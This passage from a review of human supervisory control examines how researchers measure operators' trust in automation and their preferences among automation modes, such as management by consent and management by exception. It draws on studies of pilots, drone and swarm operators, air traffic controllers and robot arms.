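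Another difficulty is that the percentages measure how often an operator expects a drone to malfunction, not whether she is willing to depend on it. Of two operators who both expect malfunctions 10 per cent of the time, one may be willing to depend on the drone to fly over a missile battery and the other may not.

Scores from different trust questionnaires can't be compared with each other, because the questionnaires measure different things. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021) cites a comparison of two validated questionnaires, one for automation in general and one for robots, which found that they capture distinct perceptions. The questionnaire described in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) has 19 statements, including "The developers are trustworthy", which has no counterpart in the Jian scale.

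### Ratings during the task

The Jian scale has twelve statements, which are too many to answer during a mission, so researchers often wait until the end and miss how trust changed along the way. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a short version with three statements: the user is confident in the system, the system is reliable, and the user can trust it.

Two experiments with about 180 people each tested the short questionnaire. Participants read a story about an AI assistant that performed well or badly, or that acted with more or less integrity, and then answered either the long or the short version. Participants gave the better assistant higher scores on both versions, and both sets of scores predicted how strongly people said they intended to follow its advice. As the paper acknowledges, people may not act as they intend. People who answer two sets of questions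 about the same story within minutes also tend to keep their answers consistent, so the scores probably predicted intentions better than they would in a control room.

In Williams and colleagues' study, supervisors reported changes in their trust as they worked, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report, resuming only when they made one. This method captures the timing of changes well, but the level of trust is less certain because every later value depends on the starting value, which in this study came from the robot questionnaire. At least one swarm experiment used a slider instead.

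Frequent questions show in more detail how trust changes over time, but they may also change the trust being measured. Hopko and Mehta warn that asking about trust prompts participants to think about it, which can disrupt the experiment. Pilots and drivers questioned at work may also give the answer their employer would like to hear.

### What operators do

Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting the operator, and the ground station often already stores the data. Li and colleagues list agreement with the automation, decision time and delegation among the usual behavioural measures. The table gives the usual interpretation of four recorded behaviours and other possible causes of each.

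| Trace | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides and rejected proposals | Many suggest low trust | The proposals were bad, or the operator knew something the planner didn't |
| Checks, such as opening the sensor page before deciding | Many suggest low trust | She had time to spare, or the rules require a check |
| Time in an automatic mode | A lot suggests high trust | She was busy, or the mission started in that mode |
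| Time taken to accept a proposal | A short time suggests high trust | The case was easy, or the deadline was close |

All four traces are operator behaviors, so they measure reliance, and trust is only one cause of reliance. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* calls reliance a proxy for trust. The two generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely, because workload, risk and the automation's performance also affect whether people use it. Scharowski and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a study recording only reliance hasn't really measured trust.

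*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that the same decision to rely on automation can go with high perceived trustworthiness in one person and low perceived trustworthiness in another. Suppose two operators each accept 18 of 20 proposed detours. One accepts almost everything within two seconds. The other looks up every radar, compares the detour with the map and finds two that are wrong. The second operator's reliance depends on her own checks, and she may trust the planner very little.

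Recording checks as well as acceptances would distinguish these two operators, unless the second is too busy to check. Her log would then look like the first operator's.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between what people report and what they do, and others that did not. In one of those that did not, people's estimates of how reliable an aid was didn't match how they used it. In another, people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and the gap between their reported trust and their behaviour was large enough for the researchers to call it a "trust reliance paradox". The gap seems less paradoxical if one expects trust to be only one of several causes of behaviour.

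How well an operator's behavior indicates trust also depends on the automation mode. Under management by consent, an operator has to decide to accept a detour. Under management by exception, the detour goes ahead unless she vetoes it, so she may have studied it and agreed, or she may not have seen it. A low number of vetoes is therefore weaker evidence of trust than an equally low number of rejections under management by consent.

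An experimenter who wants to learn about trust from reliance should have the automation make some wrong proposals. If every proposal is right, a careful operator will end up accepting all of them, just as a careless one does. The experimenter should also keep workload, risk and the effort of changing modes the same for everyone. Operators will still differ in how much confidence they have in their own flying, so it is best to ask them about trust as well.

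### Brain, skin and eyes

Bodily signals can be recorded continuously, without interrupting the operator to ask questions. Hopko and Mehta reviewed eleven experiments that manipulated trust in automation and recorded brain activity, mostly with electrodes on the scalp. In most of them, a computer gave correct and incorrect answers at different rates. People's brains responded differently to correct and incorrect answers, and these responses were correlated with trust ratings. However, the tasks ranged from financial games to luggage screening, and the brain locations differed across experiments. Nobody knows yet whether a signal found in one task would measure trust in another.

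Signals from the rest of the body are easier to record but harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report that lower skin conductance, a sign of lower arousal, goes with higher trust, but an operator may also have low arousal because they are bored or tired. Heart rate is similarly ambiguous because physical effort and anxiety both raise it.

Eye movements are closer to the supervisor's work because she monitors by looking. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) tried to use them to detect whether an operator's trust was too low, too high or about right. They recruited 12 people from a university but lost two recordings to interruptions or equipment faults, so they analysed data from 10 people aged 19 to 28. Participants watched a map with up to ten moving targets, such as aircraft. When an automated agent detected a suspicious target near an important area, an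 alert appeared and the participant accepted or rejected it.

Each participant did 30 of these tasks at each of four reliability levels (50, 70, 80 and 90 per cent) and was told the level in advance. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every six tasks, which gave 200 scores for 1,200 tasks. Wang and colleagues used a Beta model of the kind Guo and Yang developed to estimate trust after the other tasks.

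They then put trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with the agent's actual percentage of correct outcomes. They counted trust more than 5 per cent below that figure as under-trust, trust more than 5 per cent above it as over-trust, and everything in between as calibrated. To predict these labels from eye movements, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

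| State | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Under-trust | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Over-trust | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Precision is the share of the program's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of actual cases that it detected. The program found most cases of under-trust but missed about half the cases of over-trust, which is probably the state that a safety manager would most want to detect. It usually misclassified the missed cases as calibrated trust, and it almost never confused over-trust with under-trust. The most useful signals were the time the eyes spent jumping between points and how this compared with the time spent resting on a point. Wang and colleagues interpret a lot of jumping as a sign that people are checking up on the automation.

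These results are promising, but the labels assume without justification that a questionnaire score of 80 is the correct amount of trust in an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who answers 6 out of 7 to every question gets a trust score of 86 if 6 is divided by 7, which counts as over-trust for this agent. If the scale is instead adjusted so that an answer of 1 scores zero, the same person scores 83 and counts as calibrated.

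Most of the labels also rest on trust estimated by the Beta model rather than trust reported by participants. The model lowers its estimate whenever the agent fails. If people also look around more after a failure, the program could score well by detecting recent failures rather than trust. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the training and test data came from different people, so the program may also have learned the viewing habits of the ten participants. An obvious next step is to test it on people whose data it wasn't trained on.

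A second program predicted the exact trust score in the cases that the first had classified as calibrated, and it explained 90 per cent of the variance. This result is less impressive than it looks because one of the program's inputs was the agent's reliability. Calibrated trust is by definition within 5 per cent of reliability, so that input alone gives a close estimate of the score.

### Asking which mode operators prefer

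An operator can trust a mode without wanting to use it, so researchers need to ask about preference separately. They commonly ask for a stated preference in four ways, which produce different kinds of information.

After flying a mission in one mode, the operator can rate how much she would like to use that mode again, for example from 1 to 7. Ratings collected after each trial show how strong a preference is and whether it changes with practice, but it is hard to separate the effect of the mode from that of the mission. If the drones found the crew quickly, she may rate the mode highly for a success that was mostly luck. People also use scales differently, so one operator's 5 may be another's 7. It is therefore safer to compare ratings of different modes by the same operator than ratings by different operators.

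Ranking removes that problem. The operator puts the modes in order of preference at the end, as airline pilots have done with levels of automation. A ranking shows which mode the operator prefers, but not by how much. It also forces an order on operators who have no preference or whose preference depends on the situation. For example, an operator might prefer management by consent when it is quiet and management by exception when it is busy, which a single ranking can't record.

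In a paired comparison, the operator chooses between two modes at a time. This is easier than ordering a long list, and it can expose inconsistencies that a ranking would hide. However, the number of pairs grows quickly. Three modes make 3 pairs, but ten levels of automation make 45. Jian and colleagues used paired comparisons to judge the similarity of 30 words, which made 435 pairs and took each participant one to two hours. Comparing modes takes even more time, because the operator should work with both modes before comparing them.

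The fourth method is to describe scenarios and ask operators which automation mode they would choose in each. One description might combine four drones, heavy radio traffic, warnings that are right nine times out of ten and 20 seconds to veto a detour. Researchers can estimate how much each feature matters by varying one at a time, or several in a planned pattern. They can also ask about situations too dangerous or expensive to stage, or about features that don't exist yet, such as a planner whose goals the operator can set. However, the answers are only operators' predictions of their own behavior. Someone reading about heavy radio traffic in a quiet office may wrongly imagine that she would check every detour.

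### From pairs to a scale

A common way to analyse paired comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that someone prefers option *i* to option *j* is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so one strength can be set to 1. In a hypothetical group of 20 operators, 15 prefer consent to exception and 12 prefer exception to manual control.

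- 15 of 20 is 75 per cent, so the strength of consent is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times that of exception.
- 12 of 20 is 60 per cent, so the strength of exception is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 times that of manual control.
- With manual control at 1, exception is at 1.5 and consent at 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

The model therefore predicts that the share preferring consent to manual control is

$$P(\text{consent over manual}) = \frac{4.5}{4.5 + 1} \approx 0.82$$

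About 16 of the 20 operators preferred consent, but they might all have preferred it only slightly.

Suppose the researchers also ask about this pair, and only 9 of the 20 operators choose consent. That result is difficult to explain by chance alone, even with so few operators. If the answers are treated as independent, the first two results are compatible with a prediction that anywhere from roughly 54 to 95 per cent would choose consent. A count of 14 (70 per cent) would be well within that range, but 9 (45 per cent) is below it.

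The more interesting possibility is that no single scale of strength describes these operators. This doesn't mean that any of them is confused. The following group produces exactly these counts:

| Order of preference | Operators |
|---|---|
| Consent, exception, manual | 7 |
| Manual, consent, exception | 6 |
| Exception, manual, consent | 5 |
| Consent, manual, exception | 2 |

Every operator here ranks the modes with perfect consistency. Six apparently want as much control as they can get, and five want either to be left alone by the system or to do the job themselves, without repeated requests for approval. An average strength for consent doesn't show either group. A designer who saw only the 82 per cent would make consent the standard mode, even though 11 of the 20 operators would rather fly by hand.

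At least 7 operators must be among both the 15 who prefer consent to exception and the 12 who prefer exception to manual. If their preferences are consistent, these operators also prefer consent to manual. So if fewer than 7 operators prefer consent to manual, at least one operator's preferences are circular. This can happen when people judge different pairs by different standards, such as comparing consent with exception by how much control they keep, but consent with manual by how often the system interrupts them. It can also happen when the comparisons take place under different conditions, such as one after a quiet mission and another after a busy one. Researchers should check both explanations before concluding that operators don't know what they want.

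### What distorts stated preferences

People who state a preference before using any of the automation modes are mostly reacting to a description. "Management by exception" may sound like a loss of control to someone who has never had four drones demand attention within a minute. Asking both before and after the missions is still useful because it shows how experience changes preferences, but researchers shouldn't use the earlier answers to predict what trained operators will want.

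The order in which operators try the modes also affects their answers. Manual control is likely to feel more laborious after an hour of management by exception than at the start of the day, and the last mode benefits from what the operator has learned in the earlier ones. Three modes can come in six orders, and studies usually assign the same number of people to each. This balances the group average, but an individual operator's ranking may still partly reflect the order she was given.

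A short experiment can also end before operators see a failure that would change their preference. Suppose a planner fails once in 50 proposals and each operator sees 20. About two-thirds of the operators will never see it fail, so they will judge a planner that appears perfect. Wang and colleagues' experiment took about 40 minutes per person, and the people who rated Scharowski and colleagues' car never operated it. Such experiments can measure first impressions, but not what operators will prefer after months of false alarms.

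Some questions mix liking with trust. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, trust scores were moderately correlated with positive feelings during the video. This is reasonable if trust is partly a feeling, but it also means that a pleasant display might raise trust scores without making the automation any better. "How comfortable were you with this mode?" is therefore a bad question, since a high answer could mean that the operator expected good detours, enjoyed the quiet or liked the colours. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that many questionnaires similarly mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. It is better to ask operators separately whether they expect the planner to keep the drones out of range and which mode they would choose tomorrow.

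### Letting operators choose

Researchers can also measure preference without asking operators, by letting them change modes freely and logging every switch. This gives a revealed preference, because operators choose modes during the work and face the consequences. The log contains the time spent in each mode, the number of switches and what was happening before each one. It can show a pattern the operator may not have noticed, such as moving to management by exception whenever the radio gets busy.

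A system log can show which automation mode an operator chose, but not why she chose it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* lists choosing between manual and automatic tasks, and choosing a level of automation, among the behaviours used to measure trust. Researchers can therefore treat the same log entry as a measure of trust in one study and of preference in another. The entry alone isn't enough to establish either, because the operator may have chosen the mode to cope with her workload, to follow a rule or to look good to whoever reads the log.

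The time an operator spends in a mode and the number of times she switches to it can suggest opposite preferences. An operator who takes manual control ten times in an hour, for 20 seconds each, spends less than 6 per cent of the hour in that mode. Yet she might strongly prefer manual control for the few detours that matter most to her. Reporting choices separately for different situations is therefore more informative than adding up the minutes.

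Revealed preference also depends on the effort of switching modes. If changing the mode takes three menus and eight seconds, an operator busy with radio calls may stay in a mode she dislikes, especially if she expects the busy period to end soon, and her log will look like that of an operator who is content with the mode.

Randomly assigning operators to different starting modes shows how much the starting mode affects the time they spend in each. Suppose operators who start in consent spend 80 per cent of their time there, while operators who start in exception spend only 30 per cent of their time in consent. If preference alone decided the mode, the two figures would be about equal. The gap of 50 percentage points is the effect of the starting mode. Operators may still slightly prefer consent, since those who started in exception spent 30 per cent of their time in the other mode, compared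 with 20 per cent for those who started in consent.

Researchers can reduce the effort of switching modes by giving each mode its own button. They can also have operators pick a mode before every mission, with none preselected, so that every choice takes the same effort. This gives a clearer measure of preference, but it doesn't show when an operator would have switched during the mission.

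## Which modes do operators prefer, and why?

Most airline pilots say they prefer management by consent. In a robot experiment, people who could either steer by hand or let the robot drive chose to let it drive about three-quarters of the time. The pilots were judging who should decide, while the robot operators were choosing who should steer, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. The reasons for either group's choice are harder to establish.

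### What airline pilots say

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter studied pilots' preferences twice. In their 1998 study, pilots ranked five implementations of cockpit automation across 15 scenarios, so their preferences could vary with the situation.

A 2000 study surveyed 206 airline pilots, mostly in their forties and fifties, about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as their reason. That reason nearly restates the preference, since management by consent gives pilots more control than the other two strategies.

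The preference also depended on the situation. Pilots moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. Their general preference for management by consent would therefore be a poor guide to what they want during a hectic approach.

Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of the pilots (about 161) at some point. Substantial numbers also complained that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. A pilot could have both complaints because they might disconnect one system by accident and struggle to correct another. Olson adds that in the 1998 study, more than 75 per cent of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, while fewer concerned taking manual control. A pilot who rejects a proposed descent still has to tell the system what to do instead, so the option to refuse is less useful if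 that takes a minute of typing.

These are all stated preferences. Airline pilots use automation in their daily work, so they weren't judging the modes by name alone. But each pilot presumably had a familiar aircraft in mind, so their answers can't be tied to a particular level of automation reliability. The answers are also more than 25 years old.

More recent evidence from robotics addresses only who should start an intervention. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that 25 of 27 participants were willing to help a robot if it asked, while the other two had no preference. Most wanted the robot to ask explicitly. The paper describes this preference as stronger among novices, but expertise had no significant effect. A robot that asks for help leaves the decision with the operator, much as consent does. It also saves the operator from watching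 for trouble, so people could prefer it either because they want a say or because they want to monitor less.

### People who let the robot drive

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, recorded what operators did when they could choose the mode. Twenty people each guided a simulated wheeled robot through a disaster site to a trapped victim and back five times. They could drive it with a joystick or click on a destination and let the robot plan and drive the route. For ten of them, only the operator could switch modes, by pressing a button. The other ten had mixed-initiative control, in which the robot's software could also switch modes.

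In each trial, noise in the robot's laser scanner made its autonomous driving worse for 30 seconds. For another 30 seconds, the operator had to judge whether pairs of pictured objects were identical, and this task had priority over operating the robot. One experimenter, an expert with the system, also did one trial under each arrangement.

| Who could change the mode | Time in autonomy, first trial | Time in autonomy, fifth trial | Expert's trial |
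|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 84% | 79% | 63% |
| Operator or robot | 71% | 77% | 59% |

Chiou and colleagues conclude that operators prefer autonomy to driving by hand in navigation tasks. The operator-only group is better evidence for this, because in the other group the software made some of the mode changes.

The time people spent on the picture task can't fully explain how much they used autonomy. The task took up 30 seconds of a trial lasting about 280 seconds, or 11 per cent, while the operator-only group used autonomy for about 80 per cent of the trial. Some may have stayed in autonomy because they knew the pictures were coming but didn't know when. However, they had little need to prepare that far ahead, since changing modes took only one button press.

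A better objection is that the participants were trying to do well, so the log shows which mode they thought would work, which may differ from the one they liked. Chiou and colleagues had told them to finish quickly and avoid collisions, and every collision happened during manual driving, so even someone who enjoyed driving might have let the robot do it. The expert drove manually more and finished several seconds faster, perhaps because he knew when his own driving would beat the robot's. But he was only one person and had helped run the experiment.

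Training may also affect which modes operators prefer. Chiou and colleagues cite an earlier search-and-rescue study by Marble and colleagues in which some participants rejected the autonomous modes and preferred the more manual ones. Marble and colleagues suggested that too little training in the autonomous modes could be the reason. Their participants had 20 minutes to get to know the system, then did sample tasks until they said they were ready. Training took about as long in Chiou and colleagues' experiment, but participants first had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision, so all of them had used autonomy successfully before the first trial.

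### A trust index that is not a preference

Another experiment also seems at first to support giving automation more control. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Bristol operated a robot arm in Genoa to wipe a surface, as they might when taking a contamination sample in a nuclear plant. Each person used a joystick, a touchscreen, and a one-click mode in which the arm replayed a stored movement under supervision.

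The paper says that supervision produced the highest trust, but its figures put the joystick slightly ahead. Compared with the touchscreen, the trust index was 0.06 higher with the joystick and 0.04 higher with supervision. The interval for the difference between supervision and the touchscreen runs from −0.01 to 0.09, so supervision may not have raised the index at all.

Even a clear result would reveal little about operators' preferences, because nobody chose a mode and the trust index was a statistical model's estimate, not a rating. The model used task performance and bodily signals, including blinking, skin conductance and facial temperature. García Cárdenas and colleagues used the same kinds of signals to calculate an index of mental load. They found that trust was higher when load was lower, but some of that correlation may arise because the two indices share inputs.

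The workload ratings are much clearer, averaging 52 with the joystick, 43 with the touchscreen and 31 under supervision on a 0-to-100 questionnaire. The lower workload could be a good reason to prefer supervision, at least for a task that never changes. The researchers included the one-click mode only to show how low workload could go, since real decontamination work requires decisions along the way.

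### Attention and the choice of level

How much automation people want may also depend on how well they handle several things at once. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* by measuring attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and to shift attention between tasks. They gave 303 American psychology students a questionnaire about it and asked how much help they would want in a detection task from a computer that was right 90 per cent of the time. The quarter with the lowest attentional control wanted 67.5 per cent on average, and the quarter with the highest wanted 61.5 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and both groups wanted the computer to do most of the work.

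Thropp and colleagues then had 18 students from each of these groups do such a task. Lines flashed on a screen and tones sounded in headphones, and the students had to pick out the short ones. They could change freely among four levels:

- The student did everything.
- The student answered first, saw the computer's answer and could then change her own.
- Student and computer each took the lead on one side of the screen or one ear.
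- The computer answered and the student had three seconds to veto it, which is management by exception.

Hardly anyone used the split arrangement, possibly because working out a strategy for it took extra effort. Students used the veto level 30 per cent of the time when they handled one type of signal and 41 per cent when they handled both. This fits the pilots' statement that they want more automation when busy. However, everyone did the combined task last, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the computer could also have contributed to the increase.

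Students also used the veto level more for lines than for tones. They apparently handed over the work they found harder, as they were considerably worse at telling short lines from long ones. The order of the tasks affects this comparison less, because half of the students started with lines and half with tones.

The evidence about attentional control is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Students with low attentional control spent 44 per cent of their time at the veto level and 14 per cent at the fully manual level, against 29 and 30 per cent for those with high attentional control. But the difference between the groups in how they divided their time was far from statistically significant. Thropp and colleagues rely partly on a separate test showing that the low group used the veto level more than the manual level, which doesn't show that the high group chose differently.

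Thirty-two other students each had to stay at one level. Those at the veto level told targets from non-targets better than those who answered first and then saw the computer's answer. The students who were free to choose nevertheless spent more than half their time away from the veto level, so either they had a reason other than accuracy or they misjudged which level was more accurate. Some of their comments suggest they misjudged, since they said they generally trusted their own decisions and found the computer's suggestions reassuring.

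### Advice that matches the operator's own method

An operator may object less to the mode than to how the system solves the problem. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined this with air traffic controllers who had to resolve conflicts, situations in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other.

Westin recorded how sixteen experienced controllers solved the same conflict four times without knowing that it was repeated. In a later simulation, each controller received advice presented as coming from an automated system. The advice was either a replay of the controller's own solution or a colleague's different solution, which was also safe and workable. The system worked by consent in some runs and by exception in others.

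Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. Yet they disagreed with their own solutions in 25 per cent of cases. A later analysis of the manual solutions found that controllers were consistent in their broad approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not in details such as whether to turn it left or right. This may explain the disagreement, because a replay could match a controller's general method and still differ from what he or she would have done that day.

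Westin also tested whether controllers object to advice because it comes from a machine. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from a person or an automated system. In questionnaires they slightly favoured the human adviser, but their behaviour in the simulator showed no preference. With five people, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. In another experiment, nine trainees understood the advice better with a display that showed more about how the two aircraft affected each other. They accepted their own solutions slightly more often than other people's, and the clearer display didn't change that difference.

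These experiments show that controllers may resist a safe proposal because of how it solves the problem. They don't show which mode the controllers preferred, because accepting advice is a form of reliance. In the search mission, an operator who always sends drones around the north side of a radar may reject a good southern detour, and a researcher reading her log could mistake this for dislike of the planner or a wish to keep control.

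### Control, responsibility, doubt or workload?

An operator might prefer management by consent because she wants control for its own sake, because she is responsible for the outcome, or because she doubts the system. Her workload also matters, since she needs time to look at the proposals. Most of these reasons fit into a simple rule, under which checking a proposal is worthwhile if

$$p \cdot q \cdot H > c$$

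Here *p* is the probability that the proposal is wrong, *q* is the probability that she would notice, *H* is the harm a wrong action would do, and *c* is the burden of checking, including the attention she takes away from other work.

Suppose 4 per cent of the planner's detours are wrong, the operator notices half of the wrong ones when she checks, and each wrong detour wastes 600 seconds of searching. Checking then saves an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × 600 = 12 seconds per proposal. If a check takes 5 seconds, she should prefer management by consent. If heavy radio traffic makes a check equivalent to losing 20 seconds, she should prefer management by exception. She should also prefer management by exception if a check takes 5 seconds but a wrong detour would waste only 60, because checking then saves 1.2 seconds per proposal.

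Time pressure can reduce *q* as well as raise *c*. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) found that pilots often missed conflicts in what they were asked to approve, especially when short of time. If the operator notices only one wrong detour in ten, checking saves an average of 2.4 seconds but takes 5.

The rule reproduces all three shifts in the pilot survey, so the pilots' preferences seem quite reasonable. It also shows why the survey can't separate doubt from responsibility. Doubt raises the operator's estimate of *p*, while responsibility makes her give more weight to *H*. Because the rule multiplies *p* by *H*, a less critical task weakens the case for consent whether the operator prefers it out of doubt or responsibility.

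Of the four reasons for changing preference, workload has the best support. The pilots said it moved them towards management by exception, and Thropp and colleagues' students used more automation when they had two tasks, though the order of the conditions complicates that result. Workload can't be the whole explanation, because those students still did much of the work themselves when they could have accepted the computer's answers with almost no effort and been right 90 per cent of the time.

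If operators value control for its own sake, this adds a fixed benefit to the left side of the rule, and they would still have some preference for consent even when mistakes were rare and harmless. The students' choices fit this explanation, since nothing serious depended on their answers, but they could also reflect overconfidence or boredom with watching a computer label tones. The pilots' shift towards exception on less critical tasks shows only that the wish for control, if it exists, can be outweighed.

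Participants in the robot experiment readily gave up steering, but they still chose the destinations and could take over with one button. Airline pilots similarly let the autopilot hold a course they have selected. Both groups might therefore want control over decisions but care little about who does the steering. Testing this would require a robot that also chose its own destinations.

Westin's main experiment provides the best evidence for the doubt explanation, because the controllers had the same responsibility whichever solution they received, and both solutions were safe. The solutions differed in method, and an unfamiliar method may make people less sure that a solution will work. But the controllers also responded faster to their own solutions, which may have been easier to check. If so, part of the effect belongs to *c*. The pilots' surprises also fit the doubt explanation, but the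 figure of 78.2 per cent doesn't show that surprise made anyone want consent. Showing that would require comparing the surprised pilots with the 45 or so who had never been surprised.

Responsibility is a plausible but largely untested explanation for operators' preferences. Olson describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a pilot is legally and morally responsible for the flight but can't always override the automation. Consent reduces this problem by letting the pilot refuse an action before it happens. The pilots, who carry such responsibility at work, preferred consent, while the students and robot operators, who risked nothing, used a good deal of automation. But the groups also differed in age, training, task and how researchers measured their preferences.

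A direct test would have two groups fly the same missions with the same planner and choose their own mode, but only one group would have to justify every lost drone afterwards. If that group chose consent more often, responsibility would be the likely cause. Researchers should also ask both groups how reliable they think the planner is, because people who expect to be blamed may come to doubt a planner they would otherwise have let act without intervening.

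## Do operators perform best in the mode they prefer?

An operator can have sensible reasons for preferring one mode and still perform better in another. Human factors researchers call this preference-performance dissociation. Robert Bailey discussed it in a 1993 conference paper, *Performance vs. Preference*, as did Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens in 1995 in *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*. Andre and Wickens noted that it can occur even when people judge their performance immediately after finishing a task, and they advised designers to look at performance as well as preference ratings.

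The advice is sound, but it is hard to say how often operators in supervisory control prefer a mode other than the one they perform best in. To detect this, researchers must have the same people work in at least two modes, measure each person's performance in each, and find out which one they prefer. Very few experiments do all of this. Several measure trust and treat it as preference, and others never compare modes.

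Averages can also mislead, because a group's preferences can match its performance even when most of its members prefer the mode in which they do worse. Suppose 6 of 10 operators prefer management by consent and 4 prefer management by exception, and that 6 perform best with consent and 4 with exception. Although these totals match, it might be that only 2 of the 6 operators who prefer consent also perform best with it. The other 8 of the 10 operators would then all prefer their worse mode.

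### When trust and performance agree

In 2002, Ruff and colleagues compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in an experiment with up to four simulated drones. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), operators performed clearly better with management by consent than with either of the other modes. They also trusted it more than management by exception, so trust and performance ranked those two modes in the same order.

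However, the performance advantage may not be stable. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a 2004 follow-up study by Ruff and others found no difference. It would therefore be risky to cite the 2002 experiment alone as evidence that consent is the better mode for drones.

*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) found a similar agreement with a swarm, a large group of robots that coordinate their movements with their neighbours. Twenty people with an average age of 24 and no experience of swarms directed 32 simulated robots around a 200-by-200-metre area with obstacles and 100 hidden targets. Each participant completed three five-minute trials in each of three modes. Under manual control, they chose the swarm's direction by drawing a line on the screen. In the autonomous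 mode, a search algorithm chose the direction and they could only watch. In mixed-initiative control, either the participant or the system could switch between the two.

A slider let participants report their trust from −10 to +10 whenever it changed, and the program asked for a rating every 30 seconds.

| Mode | Average trust | Targets found | Correlation of trust with current performance |
|---|---|---|---|
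| Manual | 5.1 | 74.3 | −0.08 |
| Mixed-initiative | 4.0 | 66.4 | −0.01 |
| Autonomous | 2.6 | 55.6 | 0.14 |

Participants found about a third more targets when steering the swarm manually than the algorithm found on its own, and the modes ranked in the same order on average trust as on performance. Within a mode, however, trust barely correlated with performance, and a participant whose swarm was doing well at a given moment was about as likely to report low trust as high trust. The correlation was slightly higher in the autonomous mode. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the lower workload, since participants who weren't steering had more time to notice the results.

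If people weren't basing their trust on the number of targets, they must have rated the manual mode highest for another reason. Nam and colleagues think the reason was control, and their mixed-initiative trials support this. In those trials, average trust was 4.1 while the participant was steering and 3.7 while the algorithm was, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants trusted the same algorithm much less in the mode where they couldn't take over. Being able to intervene seems to have mattered more to them than whether they were steering at the time.

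The agreement between trust and performance may therefore be partly a coincidence. Operators found the most targets in the mode that gave them the most control because this algorithm was worse than people at searching among obstacles. With a better algorithm, they might have found the most targets in the autonomous mode and still trusted it least. An experiment that kept the three modes but varied the quality of the algorithm could test this fairly easily.

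Nam and colleagues also go beyond what they measured when they say their results confirm that operators prefer less automation. They did not ask participants to rank the modes or to choose one for the next trial. They came closest to measuring choice in the mixed-initiative trials, where participants steered by hand 62 per cent of the time. But that figure is doubtful evidence of preference, because the system made about 44 per cent of the mode changes.

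It is also unclear which mode participants trusted most. They filled in a trust questionnaire at the start and again after using each mode. Their questionnaire scores fell in all three modes, but least with mixed-initiative control, whereas their slider ratings were highest for manual control. Trust was higher in mixed-initiative control than in the autonomous mode on both measures, so the finding of low trust in full automation is better supported.

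The aid that operators trust most can also differ from the one that most improves their performance. In the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues, correct advice helped most when the aid named only the best pairing of units, but Nam and colleagues report that people gave higher trust ratings to the aid that ranked all the pairings. This may have been reasonable, since the aids were wrong in 20 or 40 per cent of cases and a full list showed the alternatives. Still, a designer who chose the most trusted aid would have lost some of the benefit of correct advice.

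### Blind rankings of a robot arm

A better test is to ask people which mode they prefer without telling them which one they have just used. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAPS* with a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. By itself, the model succeeded in only 8.3 per cent of attempts at the chosen tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether a person with a gamepad could help it, and how the two should share control.

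Fourteen people tried four arrangements:

- Hand control: the person made every movement.
- Takeover: the model moved the arm until the person touched the stick, and the person then had full control until letting go.
- Equal blend: the arm followed the average of the person's command and the model's whenever the person gave one.
- Agreement-based blend: the model got more weight when its movement pointed in the same direction as the person's, and less when they disagreed.

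The person often steers directly, so this isn't quite supervisory control, but it is close to the choice between automation modes. Each participant used all four arrangements and then ranked them. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam as a remote operator would.

| Arrangement on the real arm | Success | Workload (0–100) | First-place votes |
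|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 77.4% | 36.2 | 6 |
| Agreement-based blend | 67.2% | 41.2 | 3 |
| Equal blend | 64.3% | 38.5 | 4 |
| Hand control | 34.5% | 53.8 | 0 |

The most successful arrangement got the most votes, and nobody ranked manual control first. The same was true in simulation, where the agreement-based blend succeeded most often (75.0 per cent) and received 7 of 14 first-place votes, and takeover came second in both success rate (65.5 per cent) and votes (6). These results give little support to the idea that people generally prefer the mode in which they perform worse.

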